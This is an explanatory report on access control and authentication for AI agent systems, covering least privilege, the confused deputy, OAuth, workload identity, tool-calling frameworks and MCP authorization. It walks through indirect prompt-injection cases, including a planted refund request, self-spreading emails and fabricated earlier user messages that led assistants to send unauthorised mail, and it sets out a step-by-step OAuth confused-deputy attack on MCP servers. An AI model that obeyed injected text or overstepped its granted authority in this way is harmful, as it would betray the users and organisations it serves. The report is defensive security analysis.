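# Permissions and authentication in systems of AI agents: security risks and what an inventory should record

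## Before 2023: the access rules and identity systems that agents inherited

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mail service, a customer database or a payment system. To use a tool, the agent presents a credential (a password, key or token), and the tool checks whether the agent is allowed to do what it requests. Some organisations run several agents that also call one another. The agents' permissions, and the checks that agents and tools use to identify callers, limit the damage that an attacker or a mistaken agent can do. Most of those checks come from the shared computers of the 1970s and the web of the 2010s, and were designed for ordinary programs.

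A small invented deployment illustrates the terms. Alice, a support manager, asks a coordinator agent to settle refund tickets. The coordinator agent divides the work among three sub-agents: a mail agent reads customers' messages and sends replies, a records agent reads and changes customer records, and a refund agent issues refunds. Each sub-agent calls its own tool. The department has 200 customer accounts and the agents have five actions between them (read mail, send mail, read record, change record, issue refund), which gives 1,000 pairs of an action and an account, such as "issue a refund on account 17". The mail agent's work covers 400 pairs, the records agent's another 400, and the refund agent's the remaining 200.

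### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

When a request to pay back £40 on account 17 arrives at the refund tool, the tool has to establish who sent it, which is authentication, and decide whether that sender may refund account 17, which is authorization. The tool may correctly identify the refund agent as the sender and still pay a refund that it should have refused. Both words had settled meanings by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the field's basic vocabulary. Its glossary also defines a principal, the entity that receives authorizations, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". In the refund deployment, Alice is a principal, and each of the four agents ought to be one.

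A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one resource or set of resources. A principal's authority is everything it is allowed to access or bring about, which can be far more than a list of its permissions suggests. The coordinator agent may have no permission on any customer account, but its permission to send tasks to three sub-agents gives it authority over all 1,000 pairs. In a mailing-list exchange about these two words, Karp gives a similar case in which someone with permission to call a service that updates a database in response has authority to make that update (Nicol, Karp and Miller 2026).

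Karp's "authority" covers everything an actor can cause, whether intended or not. It is useful to call that full set "reach" and keep "authority" for what is intended. Suppose the department intends the mail agent only to handle messages, but the refund agent accepts requests from any other agent in the system. The mail agent then has permissions and authority over 400 pairs and a reach of 600.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already seen how hard it is to work out such a figure. To answer their question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", one has to check whether O'Hara may open the file, then whether O'Hara may change the list of people who may open it, then whether O'Hara may change who controls that list, and so on. They still mostly confined themselves to direct access. They saw no reason in principle to treat indirect access differently, but the mechanics of controlling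 it differed.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper matter most for agents. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit after a misuse because fewer privileged programs can affect one another.

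A ticket from the customer who holds account 17 requires at most five pairs, one for each action on that account. The other 995 pairs serve no purpose while the agents work on that ticket, and any of them could be misused. But an administrator who sets permissions once, at installation, can't know which customers will send tickets, and so has to give the refund agent access to all 200 accounts. This violates least privilege if the agent's job is defined as handling a single ticket, but not if the job is running the whole refund desk, which requires all 1,000 pairs.

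Complete mediation is the rule that the system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were also sceptical of schemes that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. If Alice moves to another department at noon, a refund tool that checked her authority at nine and kept the answer will go on paying refunds at her request in the afternoon. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged, however, that cutting off access at once can badly disrupt someone in the middle of a task.

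Saltzer and Schroeder also said that access should rest on explicit permission, with refusal as the default. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block somebody, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let somebody through and may never be noticed in ordinary use. They offered all of these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely.

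### The confused deputy

A program can pass every check and still do harm with access it legitimately holds. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file for writing because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output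 replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The engineers had granted the compiler that right for the sake of the statistics, and the operating system applied it to the user's request. In Hardy's account, the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot state which master's authority it is using for which file. It is a confused deputy because it acts for others but cannot keep their authority separate from its own.

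Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and its user's. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

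Better access lists do not help either. An access control list is a list, attached to a resource, of the principals who may use it. At Tymshare the rules amounted to this:

| | User's own output file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | write | no access | no access |
| Compiler, by its license | no access | write | write |

The license was too broad, and least privilege would protect the billing records by removing the compiler's right to write to (SYSX)BILL. But as Hardy warned, the user could still name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler needs write access to that file to do its job. The attack therefore works even when every entry in the table is correct and as narrow as possible, because the table records whether the compiler may write to a file but not on whose behalf it is writing.

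Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. A capability both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The engineers give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user, when running the compiler, gives it another for the debugging file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write debugging output there just by giving the file's name.

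Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argued that access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a resource. Many people had regarded them as the same information in two layouts, since one can read a table like the one above by column (who may use this file) or by row (which files this program may use). But an access-list system cannot combine a resource's name with the right to use it, because it stores the rights with the resource and a program has to ask for the resource by a separate name. They also answered the common objection that nobody can take a capability back once another program has it. The giver can hand over a capability to a go-between that forwards requests, and later tell the go-between to stop.

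Access lists have lasted partly because an administrator can read one and recognise the names, particularly when they are people's names. Naming people also makes the lists coarse. Miller and colleagues observed that access-list systems in practice identify user accounts and do not distinguish one running program from another.

The result is ambient authority, which a program's requests use automatically, without the program choosing which permission to apply. When a Unix program opens a file by name, the operating system checks the rights of the account running the program, so any program Alice starts from her account can do whatever she can do. A 2016 summary of the 2003 paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*, repeats its conclusion that confused deputy problems are "inherent in ambient authority systems". The refund agent has this problem. If the mail agent sends it "refund account 18",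 it calls the refund tool, which checks only that the refund agent may refund any of the 200 accounts and then issues the refund. If the tool required a capability for account 18 that came from the requester, the request would fail because the mail agent has no such capability.

### How a user lends access to an application

On the web, an application that needed someone's data from another service often asked for that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gained far more access than it needed. The user could not revoke one application's access without changing the password, which cut off all the others too, and a breach at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

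OAuth gives the application a credential of its own instead. The standard distinguishes four parties: the user who can grant access, the application that wants it, an authorization server that issues tokens, and a resource server that holds the data. If Alice connects the mail agent to the department's mail service, the usual sequence runs as follows:

1. The mail agent sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, with the agent's identifier, the access it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
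2. The authorization server authenticates Alice and asks whether she grants the request. Her answer is the consent on which everything afterwards rests.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the mail agent with a short code. The code works once, and the standard recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The mail agent sends this code straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
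5. The authorization server checks that it issued the code to this application and returns an access token.
6. The mail agent attaches the token to its requests, and the mail service checks the token before it releases or sends a message.

Alice's password never reaches the mail agent, and the token never passes through her browser, where other software might read it. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which lists its permissions as short strings that the authorization server defines. The server may grant fewer permissions than the application requested, but must notify the application if it does.

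A scope can follow least privilege only as closely as the service's scope strings allow. If the mail service offers only one string for reading and one for sending, Alice's single click covers 400 pairs, whichever ticket she had in mind. Within that scope the token behaves much like ambient authority on a smaller scale, since the mail agent attaches the same token to every request. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025), the current security guidance for OAuth, recommends tokens restricted to one resource server and to particular actions on particular resources. It also requires each resource server to verify those limits on every request, which amounts to complete mediation. It leaves each service to define limits that fine.

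### Credentials for programs that act without a user

When a job runs unattended, no user is present to answer a consent page. Organisations have long dealt with this through service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person. OAuth similarly lets an application authenticate as itself and receive a token for resources that someone arranged beforehand. Hardt describes the application in this case as typically acting on its own behalf.

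An API key is an even simpler credential, a long secret string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs send it with each request. Several programs can easily share one key, but the service then cannot tell them apart, so it cannot meet the requirement to identify the source of every request. The practice has carried over to agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung report in *AI Identity* (2026) that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. If the mail, records and refund agents shared one key, a log of refunds would show only that the support department had issued them.

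Workload identity addresses both the sharing and the stored secret. Its best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which gives each piece of running software a structured name and a signed document to prove it. The name combines a trust domain, such as a company or one of its departments, with a path such as "billing/payments". A program that starts with no password still needs a way to prove that it is entitled to the name.

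SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes one widely applicable method for giving programs identities. An administrator first registers the properties that a program must have to receive a given name. A SPIRE component on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with an identity document from the cloud provider. When a program on that machine requests its identity, the local component gets details about the program from the operating system: which user it runs as, where its file is, or which service account it has in Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of programs. If the details match the registered properties, the program receives a short-lived certificate and private key, which SPIRE replaces automatically.

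With this in place, the refund tool can verify that its caller is the refund agent and no other program, but not whether Alice wanted the refund. SPIFFE also advises against putting changeable facts, such as someone's role, into the identity document. A change takes full effect only when every document carrying the old version has expired, which is the same remembered-check problem as in 1975.

Credentials also differ in what a thief can do with them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, explains that anyone who holds such a token can use it in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a key. It discourages applications from putting tokens in web addresses, because servers are likely to log those addresses. Anyone who can read such a log could then read Alice's customers' mail until the token expired.

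A bound token works only for a program that can prove the token was issued to it. The program holds a private key that it never sends, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. To use the token, the program must show that it has the private key, either while setting up the encrypted connection (mutual TLS) or by signing a small proof sent with the request (DPoP). Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend binding because a copied token is useless without the key.

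Binding a token to a key does not stop a program that holds both from sending the wrong request. Tymshare's compiler would have passed any such identity check, because it was the program it claimed to be.

### Code as the unwritten limit

Access rules have always allowed more than their purposes required, but in ordinary software the program's code prevented much of the excess access from being used. If the department had automated refunds in 2015 with a conventional script, the script's service account would have been able to refund any of the 200 accounts, but its code might have contained only one way to issue a payment: find a returned order, match it to its customer, and pay back the purchase price. A reviewer could have read that code and known what the script would do with its access, so the broad permission mattered less than it appeared to, at least until someone found a bug in the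 code.

This assumption is built into the identity systems. SPIFFE defines a workload as software deployed "for a single purpose", and it checks where a process came from and how it was started. If a program does only one thing, knowing which program is calling is a good guide to what the call is for. Hardy's capabilities also depend on code, since the compiler writes statistics through the right capability because a programmer wrote the line that does so. The assumption sometimes failed, as it did at Tymshare. Hardy insisted that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when others gave the compiler its license. But an engineer could in principle have found the fault by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

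An agent has no equivalent set of places to examine. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) contrasts conventional software, which follows predefined rules and takes in clicks and form entries, with agents, which decide what to do as they run, based on emails, documents, images or recordings. Whoever sets an agent's permissions must therefore provide for tasks that nobody has yet described. South concludes that authorizing flexible agents in advance is "at odds with least privilege".

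Otsuka and colleagues emphasize that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so proving an agent's identity does not guarantee what it will do next. They write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". Randomness is probably the smaller part of the difficulty, because a model that always gave the same answer to the same text would still act on text its operators had never seen, some of it from strangers.

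Suppose the customer behind account 17 writes to complain about a broken kettle and adds a line asking for a refund on account 18. The mail agent passes the message to the refund agent, whose model treats the extra line as an instruction. This kind of attack is now known as prompt injection. The refund tool correctly authenticates the refund agent, and the token is bound, unexpired and within its scope. A capability limited to account 17 would stop the refund on account 18. But an agent working through a queue of tickets may well hold capabilities for both accounts, and which one it uses then depends on how its model interprets the customer's message.

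## 2023 and 2024: language models receive tools and their users' credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. In early 2023 developers began connecting models to mailboxes, search engines and databases. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to decide which outside services to call, when, and with what arguments. Most developers used a simpler method, which Willison described in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The developer tells the model to write a line such as "action:search_email" whenever it needs a search, then writes code that looks for that line and runs the search. Willison's version took a few dozen lines of Python. In June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models trained to recognise when a request needed a tool and to write the call in a fixed format.

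### What happens in a tool call

The model never operates the tool itself. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, divides the process into five steps. In the refund deployment they run as follows:

1. The refund agent's program sends the model the ticket and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments.
2. The model returns a request: the name "issue_refund", with the arguments "account 17" and "£40".
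3. The program finds the function with that name and runs it. The function attaches the department's payment key and contacts the payment service.
4. The program sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a final answer or requests another call.

Many developers use a ready-made version of this loop from a software framework such as LangChain. The program holds the payment key, and the model does not need to see it. An attacker who controls the model's output may therefore be unable to read the key, but can still get the program to use it. For this reason, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) treats the application and its tools as trusted and the model as "an untrusted parser and planner".

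The natural place for a permission check is between the second and third steps. By then the program has the exact tool, account and amount, and it can identify whose ticket started the work. It could block a payment to account 18 if the ticket came from account 17.

Frameworks usually check less than this. They reject a tool name that is not on the list, and they often check that the arguments have the right form, so a request to refund "kettle" pounds fails. Checking the form does not catch a request that names account 18 instead of account 17, because both are well formed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise distinguishes the list of available tools, which determines what an agent can call, from authorization, which determines what it is allowed to do.

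OpenAI's guide advises developers to leave the order number out of the tool's arguments if the program already knows it, and to have code supply it. The guide offers this as advice on reliability, but the practice also takes some of these choices away from the model. The model could not enter "18" as the order number in a refund tool built this way.

In 2023 such precautions were up to each developer. The basic loop that Willison described ran any request it found in the model's output. In its June announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that text returned by a tool could instruct the model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase. Willison considered human approval the best defence then available, but expected it to fail because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. It would also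 require Alice to approve each refund individually, when she had wanted to delegate the task.

### How a stranger's text directs the agent

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly described people typing adversarial instructions into a chatbot they were using themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for permissions. In this form, an attacker who has no contact with the model plants text where the model will later read it, such as in a web page, an email or a code comment.

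They built a test assistant that could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to read the address book and forward the attacker's text to the user's contacts, whose assistants might read it and do the same. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, which compromised it again. The team also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat with text hidden in a web page. They reported no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

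Greshake and colleagues called models "vulnerable gatekeepers" to the systems behind them. Two months later Willison identified the most dangerous form of the attack as a confused deputy problem. It closely resembles the Tymshare case, because the sender of the email has no right to read the user's address book or send mail from the user's account, but the assistant has both and uses them for the sender. The agent's case is worse in one respect, because Tymshare's user could supply only a file name, whereas the sender can influence which tool the agent calls and every argument it passes.

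A programmer could repair Tymshare's compiler by changing the lines that chose which authority to use. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models allow no equivalent repair. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the field's contents separately from the command, so that the database never treats them as instructions. A language model has no such division, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends placing limits outside it. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading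 a message from the holder of account 17 could then do only what that customer is allowed to do.

### Why better models may not be enough

Attackers can mislead agents with false data alone, without giving them an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how such data can make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where an attacker chooses, and make coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, run an attacker's code.

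False data is also central to *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). Its opening example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The statement about approval contains no command and may well be true. If the agent cannot check the approval, a genuine email and a fraudulent one can look identical, so the agent must pay both with the same probability, *p*. It therefore wrongly pays the fraudulent claim with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to one, so lowering one raises the other.

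The proof requires a claim that the agent cannot verify, but it does not show that every deployment will contain one. In this case, a signed approval or a call to the department head would settle the matter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents grow more autonomous, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each verification method covers only some of them. The "always" in their title depends on this forecast as well as the proof. They also say that defences are not futile.

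The main experiment used an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. A second model wrote attack emails and revised them after each failure, with three attempts of up to 15 rounds per scenario. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to fabricate an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The best emails also worked, unchanged, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

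The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, which a stranger might not be able to do, and newer models may resist these particular emails. But the result still counts against any design in which the model's judgement is the only barrier. Filters did little better on a separate set of emails. Two of Meta's injection detectors had to distinguish messages that asserted authority from near-identical ones that did not, and they scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

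The choice of model still affects security. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models on attacks that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the fifteen flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time and the twelve cheaper models 60.3%. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The tests used scenarios Mellafe Zuvic designed and counted attempts inside a test harness, not successful breaches. Even so, a department that moves its refund agent to a cheaper model could weaken its protection considerably without changing any permissions.

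### One credential for every agent

The same design spread from single agents to groups of agents. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), the coordinator agent commonly receives one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool, and the model decides which actions are allowed. The paper does not count how many deployments work this way, but Otsuka and colleagues' figure for shared API keys suggests that sharing credentials is widespread.

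In the refund deployment, Alice's coordinator agent would hold a token for all five actions on all 200 accounts, and each sub-agent would receive a copy. The mail agent needs only 400 action-account pairs for its work, but with that token and nothing outside the model to limit its calls, it could use all 1,000, as could the other three agents. When the customer asks for a refund on account 18, the mail agent could issue it directly instead of having to persuade the refund agent.

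A developer can narrow this by giving the mail agent's model only the mail tools. That restricts what the model can request through the framework, but the token still grants all 1,000 pairs to anyone who copies it and to any other program the agent can run. As with a shared API key, the payment service cannot distinguish the four agents.

The remaining limit is usually a sentence in the model's standing instructions, such as "only refund the customer who wrote the message". OpenAI's guide recommends using these instructions to explain when to use each tool and when not to. They help reduce honest mistakes. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to write to an outsider, which was not permitted. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that external messages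 needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. Nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive the assistant. An attacker can write in an email that the user has since changed the instruction, and the model receives both the email and the instruction as text.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a small system on this pattern and assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. In all 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the system. This follows from the design, since every sub-agent held a token for everything. The possible damage therefore grows with each tool or account the organisation adds, even if the sub-agent's task stays the same. Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker that issues each sub-agent a narrower token.

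### Two audits of agent frameworks in 2026

By 2026 the risks had been public for three years, and two audits examined whether popular frameworks had added limits of their own. Dantuluri and Sundi looked for eight protections, including authority that can only narrow each time it is delegated, tokens bound to their holders, quick revocation, and permission decisions made outside the model. They ran LangGraph 1.2.10, a framework from the makers of LangChain, with a fixed script in place of the model, so they could test how the framework handled a bad request without relying on a model to make one. For CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, they read the code that executes tools.

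None of the three frameworks provided any of the eight protections by default. In LangGraph, the scripted agent's out-of-scope calls went through. The evidence for CrewAI and AutoGen is somewhat weaker because it comes from reading code without running an attack. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in showing that these protections are missing. However, anyone can check their central finding in the public code.

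Mellafe Zuvic asked a narrower question about fixed versions of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. After the model requests a call, does any fixed rule check the actual values, and refuse if in doubt, before the tool runs? Tracing the code from request to execution gave the same answer for all of them:

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it lets through |
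|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, its arguments have the right form | Any well-formed values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | The arguments as the model wrote them |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the Stripe key | The model's choice of amount, customer and payment |

Stripe's key does limit the model, because a key without refund permission cannot be used to issue refunds. But if the key permits refunds, the model chooses the amount and the customer, at least in the public code. The audit did not cover Stripe's own remote server, which may add checks.

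To show that the gap had consequences, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. A similar test worked on LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic, who also offers a tool for checking individual calls, does not describe this as a software vulnerability, because the frameworks behaved as designed.

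In their defense, the frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to limit permissions to what the application needs and to consider read-only credentials. Microsoft's documentation for its own agent framework states that all tools run without user approval by default, and recommends turning approval on for tools that change data, send messages or spend money. Only the department knows that a ticket from account 17 should never lead to a refund on account 18, so a general-purpose library cannot have that rule built in.

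Dantuluri and Sundi accept that the frameworks make no such claim but argue that this is the problem, because the layer that should control authority is missing. The reply settles who is responsible, but it leaves the default unsafe for any developer who never reads the security page. David C notes that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. Until agent frameworks change their defaults, an organisation cannot infer its refund agent's permissions from the fact that the agent runs on LangGraph, because those permissions depend on the credential a developer supplied and the checks the developer wrote.

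## November 2024 to July 2026: how agents authenticate to tool servers

The frameworks described above kept each tool inside the agent's program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets developers put tools in separate programs that any agent supporting the protocol can find and call in the same way. A company can write one connector to its customer database and use it with all of these agents. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

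In the Model Context Protocol, a host connects to servers through clients. The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop. It creates one client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The servers offer the tools. In the refund deployment, the records agent's program is a host with a client for a "records server", which looks up customers in a database run by an outside company. When the model asks for the record of account 17, the client sends the request to the records server, which queries the database and returns the result.

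The records server now holds the database credential. Someone outside the department may have written that server, and other agents may call it. The server has to identify each caller, which was unnecessary when the tool was a function inside the agent's own program and only that agent could call it.

### Local and remote servers

How much authentication a server needs depends on where it runs. The host can start a local server on the user's computer and exchange messages with it over a private channel called stdio. Nobody on the network can send messages through that channel, so the protocol requires no login. The server gets any credential it needs for an outside service from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

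A local server runs with the user's privileges, so the main danger is the server itself. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can hide harmful code in a server or put a harmful command in the configuration that starts it. A host that offers one-click installation must therefore show the user the exact, complete command and wait for approval. The guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. OAuth would not help here, because the user has already let the attacker's code run.

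A remote server has a network address and typically serves many clients. Anyone who can reach that address can try to call the server's tools, so the server has to authenticate callers like any other web service. Some local servers listen on a network port instead of using stdio. These also need protection because a malicious web page open in the user's browser may be able to reach them.

### From no rules to OAuth

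The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, required no authentication. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace this to the protocol's origins as a tool for local connections. The protocol's first design principle was that servers should be "extremely easy to build" (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Developers who put a server online had to choose a way to authenticate callers or run the server without authentication.

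The revision of 26 March 2025 adopted OAuth 2.1 as a common method for remote servers. OAuth 2.1 is a draft update of OAuth that keeps the same basic sequence, in which Alice approves access and her client then exchanges a short code for a token.

In ordinary OAuth, the application often proves its identity with a secret when it exchanges the code. A secret stored in a host on Alice's laptop wouldn't be safe, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract it. The March revision therefore required clients to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a random value for each login and sends only a scrambled version of it with the first request. It sends the original value when it exchanges the code. The authorization server checks that the two match, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

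The revision also recommended that authorization servers let unknown clients register automatically. In the example published with the rules, the MCP server issued its own tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The rules also allowed a separate authorization server, but a developer who followed the example had to build a login system as well as a tool.

### Tokens that work at one server

After the MCP revision of 18 June 2025, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in, according to Parecki (2025), who helped write the authorization rules. If a client calls without a token, the server now refuses the request and returns the address of a document that names its authorization server, so the client can find out where to send the user.

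The same revision limited where a token works. Suppose Alice's host also connects to a weather server that an attacker runs. If the weather server and the records server accepted the same token, the attacker could save the token sent to the weather server and use it to read customer records. Since June 2025, the client has had to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token. The authorization server can then write that name into the token as its audience. An MCP server must reject any token issued for a different audience, so the records server must reject one issued for the weather server.

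This protects other servers from a stolen token, but the rules still use bearer tokens, so a thief who copies Alice's token for the records server can use it there until it expires.

Authorization was still optional in June 2025, and it remains so in the current text, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A remote server that supports authorization "should" follow the OAuth rules, which in a standard means that this is recommended but exceptions are allowed. Stricter requirements, such as the audience check, apply only to servers that choose to follow the OAuth rules. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a server authenticates anyone just because it uses MCP.

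### One request, two tokens

Many MCP servers stand in front of another service that has its own access rules. When the records agent looks up account 17, two separate credentials are involved:

1. The agent's client calls the records server with a token issued for that server.
2. The records server checks the token's audience, expiry and permissions.
3. The records server finds a second credential, which the outside database company issued for use at the database.
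4. It sends the query to the database with this second credential.
5. The database checks the second credential and returns the record, which the records server passes back to the agent.

MCP's authorization rules cover the first two steps but, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) points out, they do not specify how the server authenticates to the service behind it. The server might hold a separate token for each user, obtained through a second round of OAuth, or a single key for everybody, and the agent cannot tell which. With separate tokens, the database can refuse Alice a record that she is not allowed to see. If there is a single key, the database can identify only the records server, so any limit on Alice depends on that server's code.

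A developer can avoid storing a second credential by having the records server forward the agent's token to the database. The protocol forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. It requires the records server to accept tokens issued for the database, and so drop the audience check. A thief who stole a database token elsewhere could then use it through the records server. The database's logs may also attribute requests to the wrong program, and callers whose tokens work directly at the database can easily bypass any limits the records server places on them.

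Using two tokens creates a different risk if the records server treats one client's approval as approval for all of them. *Security Best Practices* describes an attack in which such a server becomes a confused deputy. It depends on four conditions. The records server uses one fixed identity at the database company for all its clients. It lets new clients register automatically. The database company's login page stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it need not ask for consent again. And the records server does not ask for consent itself. The attack then works as follows:

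1. Alice connects her own agent and approves access on the database company's page, which stores the cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client at the records server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker emails Alice a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. Alice clicks. The database company recognises the records server's identity and the cookie, and skips its consent page.
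5. The records server sends a code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

The attacker can now use the records server as Alice, although she approved only her own agent. As with Tymshare's compiler, every component used authority it legitimately held. The database company had Alice's consent for the records server but could not tell that the server was acting for a different client this time.

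The guidance requires a server of this kind to show its own consent page before it sends the user on. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The server must also record each user's approvals separately for each client. This protection depends on Alice reading the page, so Willison's worry about people clicking "OK" applies here too.

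### How an unknown client identifies itself

OAuth developed when many applications connected to a few large services. Each developer registered an application with a service such as Google and received an identifier for it. Parecki (2025) explains in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* why this is impractical for MCP. The protocol's public registry listed about 2,000 servers at the time, and nobody could expect the developer of a new agent to register by hand with each one.

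Automatic registration solved that problem by letting any client request an identifier from any authorization server. But authorization servers then had to accept registrations from clients they didn't know, and their lists of clients kept growing. If an operator deleted an old entry, the client had no standard way to find out, and its user might be unable to log in. Some clients registered again at every login.

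The revision of 25 November 2025 changed the default so that a client identifies itself with a web address its developer controls, such as "https://example-app.com/client.json". The authorization server fetches the document at that address, which gives the client's name and the places where the server may send codes. An attacker can still publish a client document at their own address, but to impersonate a well-known host and receive its codes, they would have to change the document on that host's site.

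The protection is weaker for applications on users' computers, because they usually receive codes at a local address where another program on the same computer may be able to listen. Parecki acknowledges that the new method still has limitations for desktop clients and hopes a later extension will address them. The authorization server also takes on a new risk because it fetches an address supplied by a stranger, so it has to make sure the address does not lead to a private system inside its own network.

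The protocol recommended the new method but did not require it, and kept automatic registration for authorization servers that did not support client documents. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is still a draft, last updated on 2 November 2026.

### Approval by the organisation

Under the standard rules, each employee decides which agents may connect to which servers. Parecki gives the example of someone who connects ChatGPT to the project-management service Asana. The employer's identity provider, which handles staff logins, records the employee's login to Asana but not the access given to ChatGPT. If 50 staff in a support department each connect an agent to five servers, there are 250 approvals and no central list of them.

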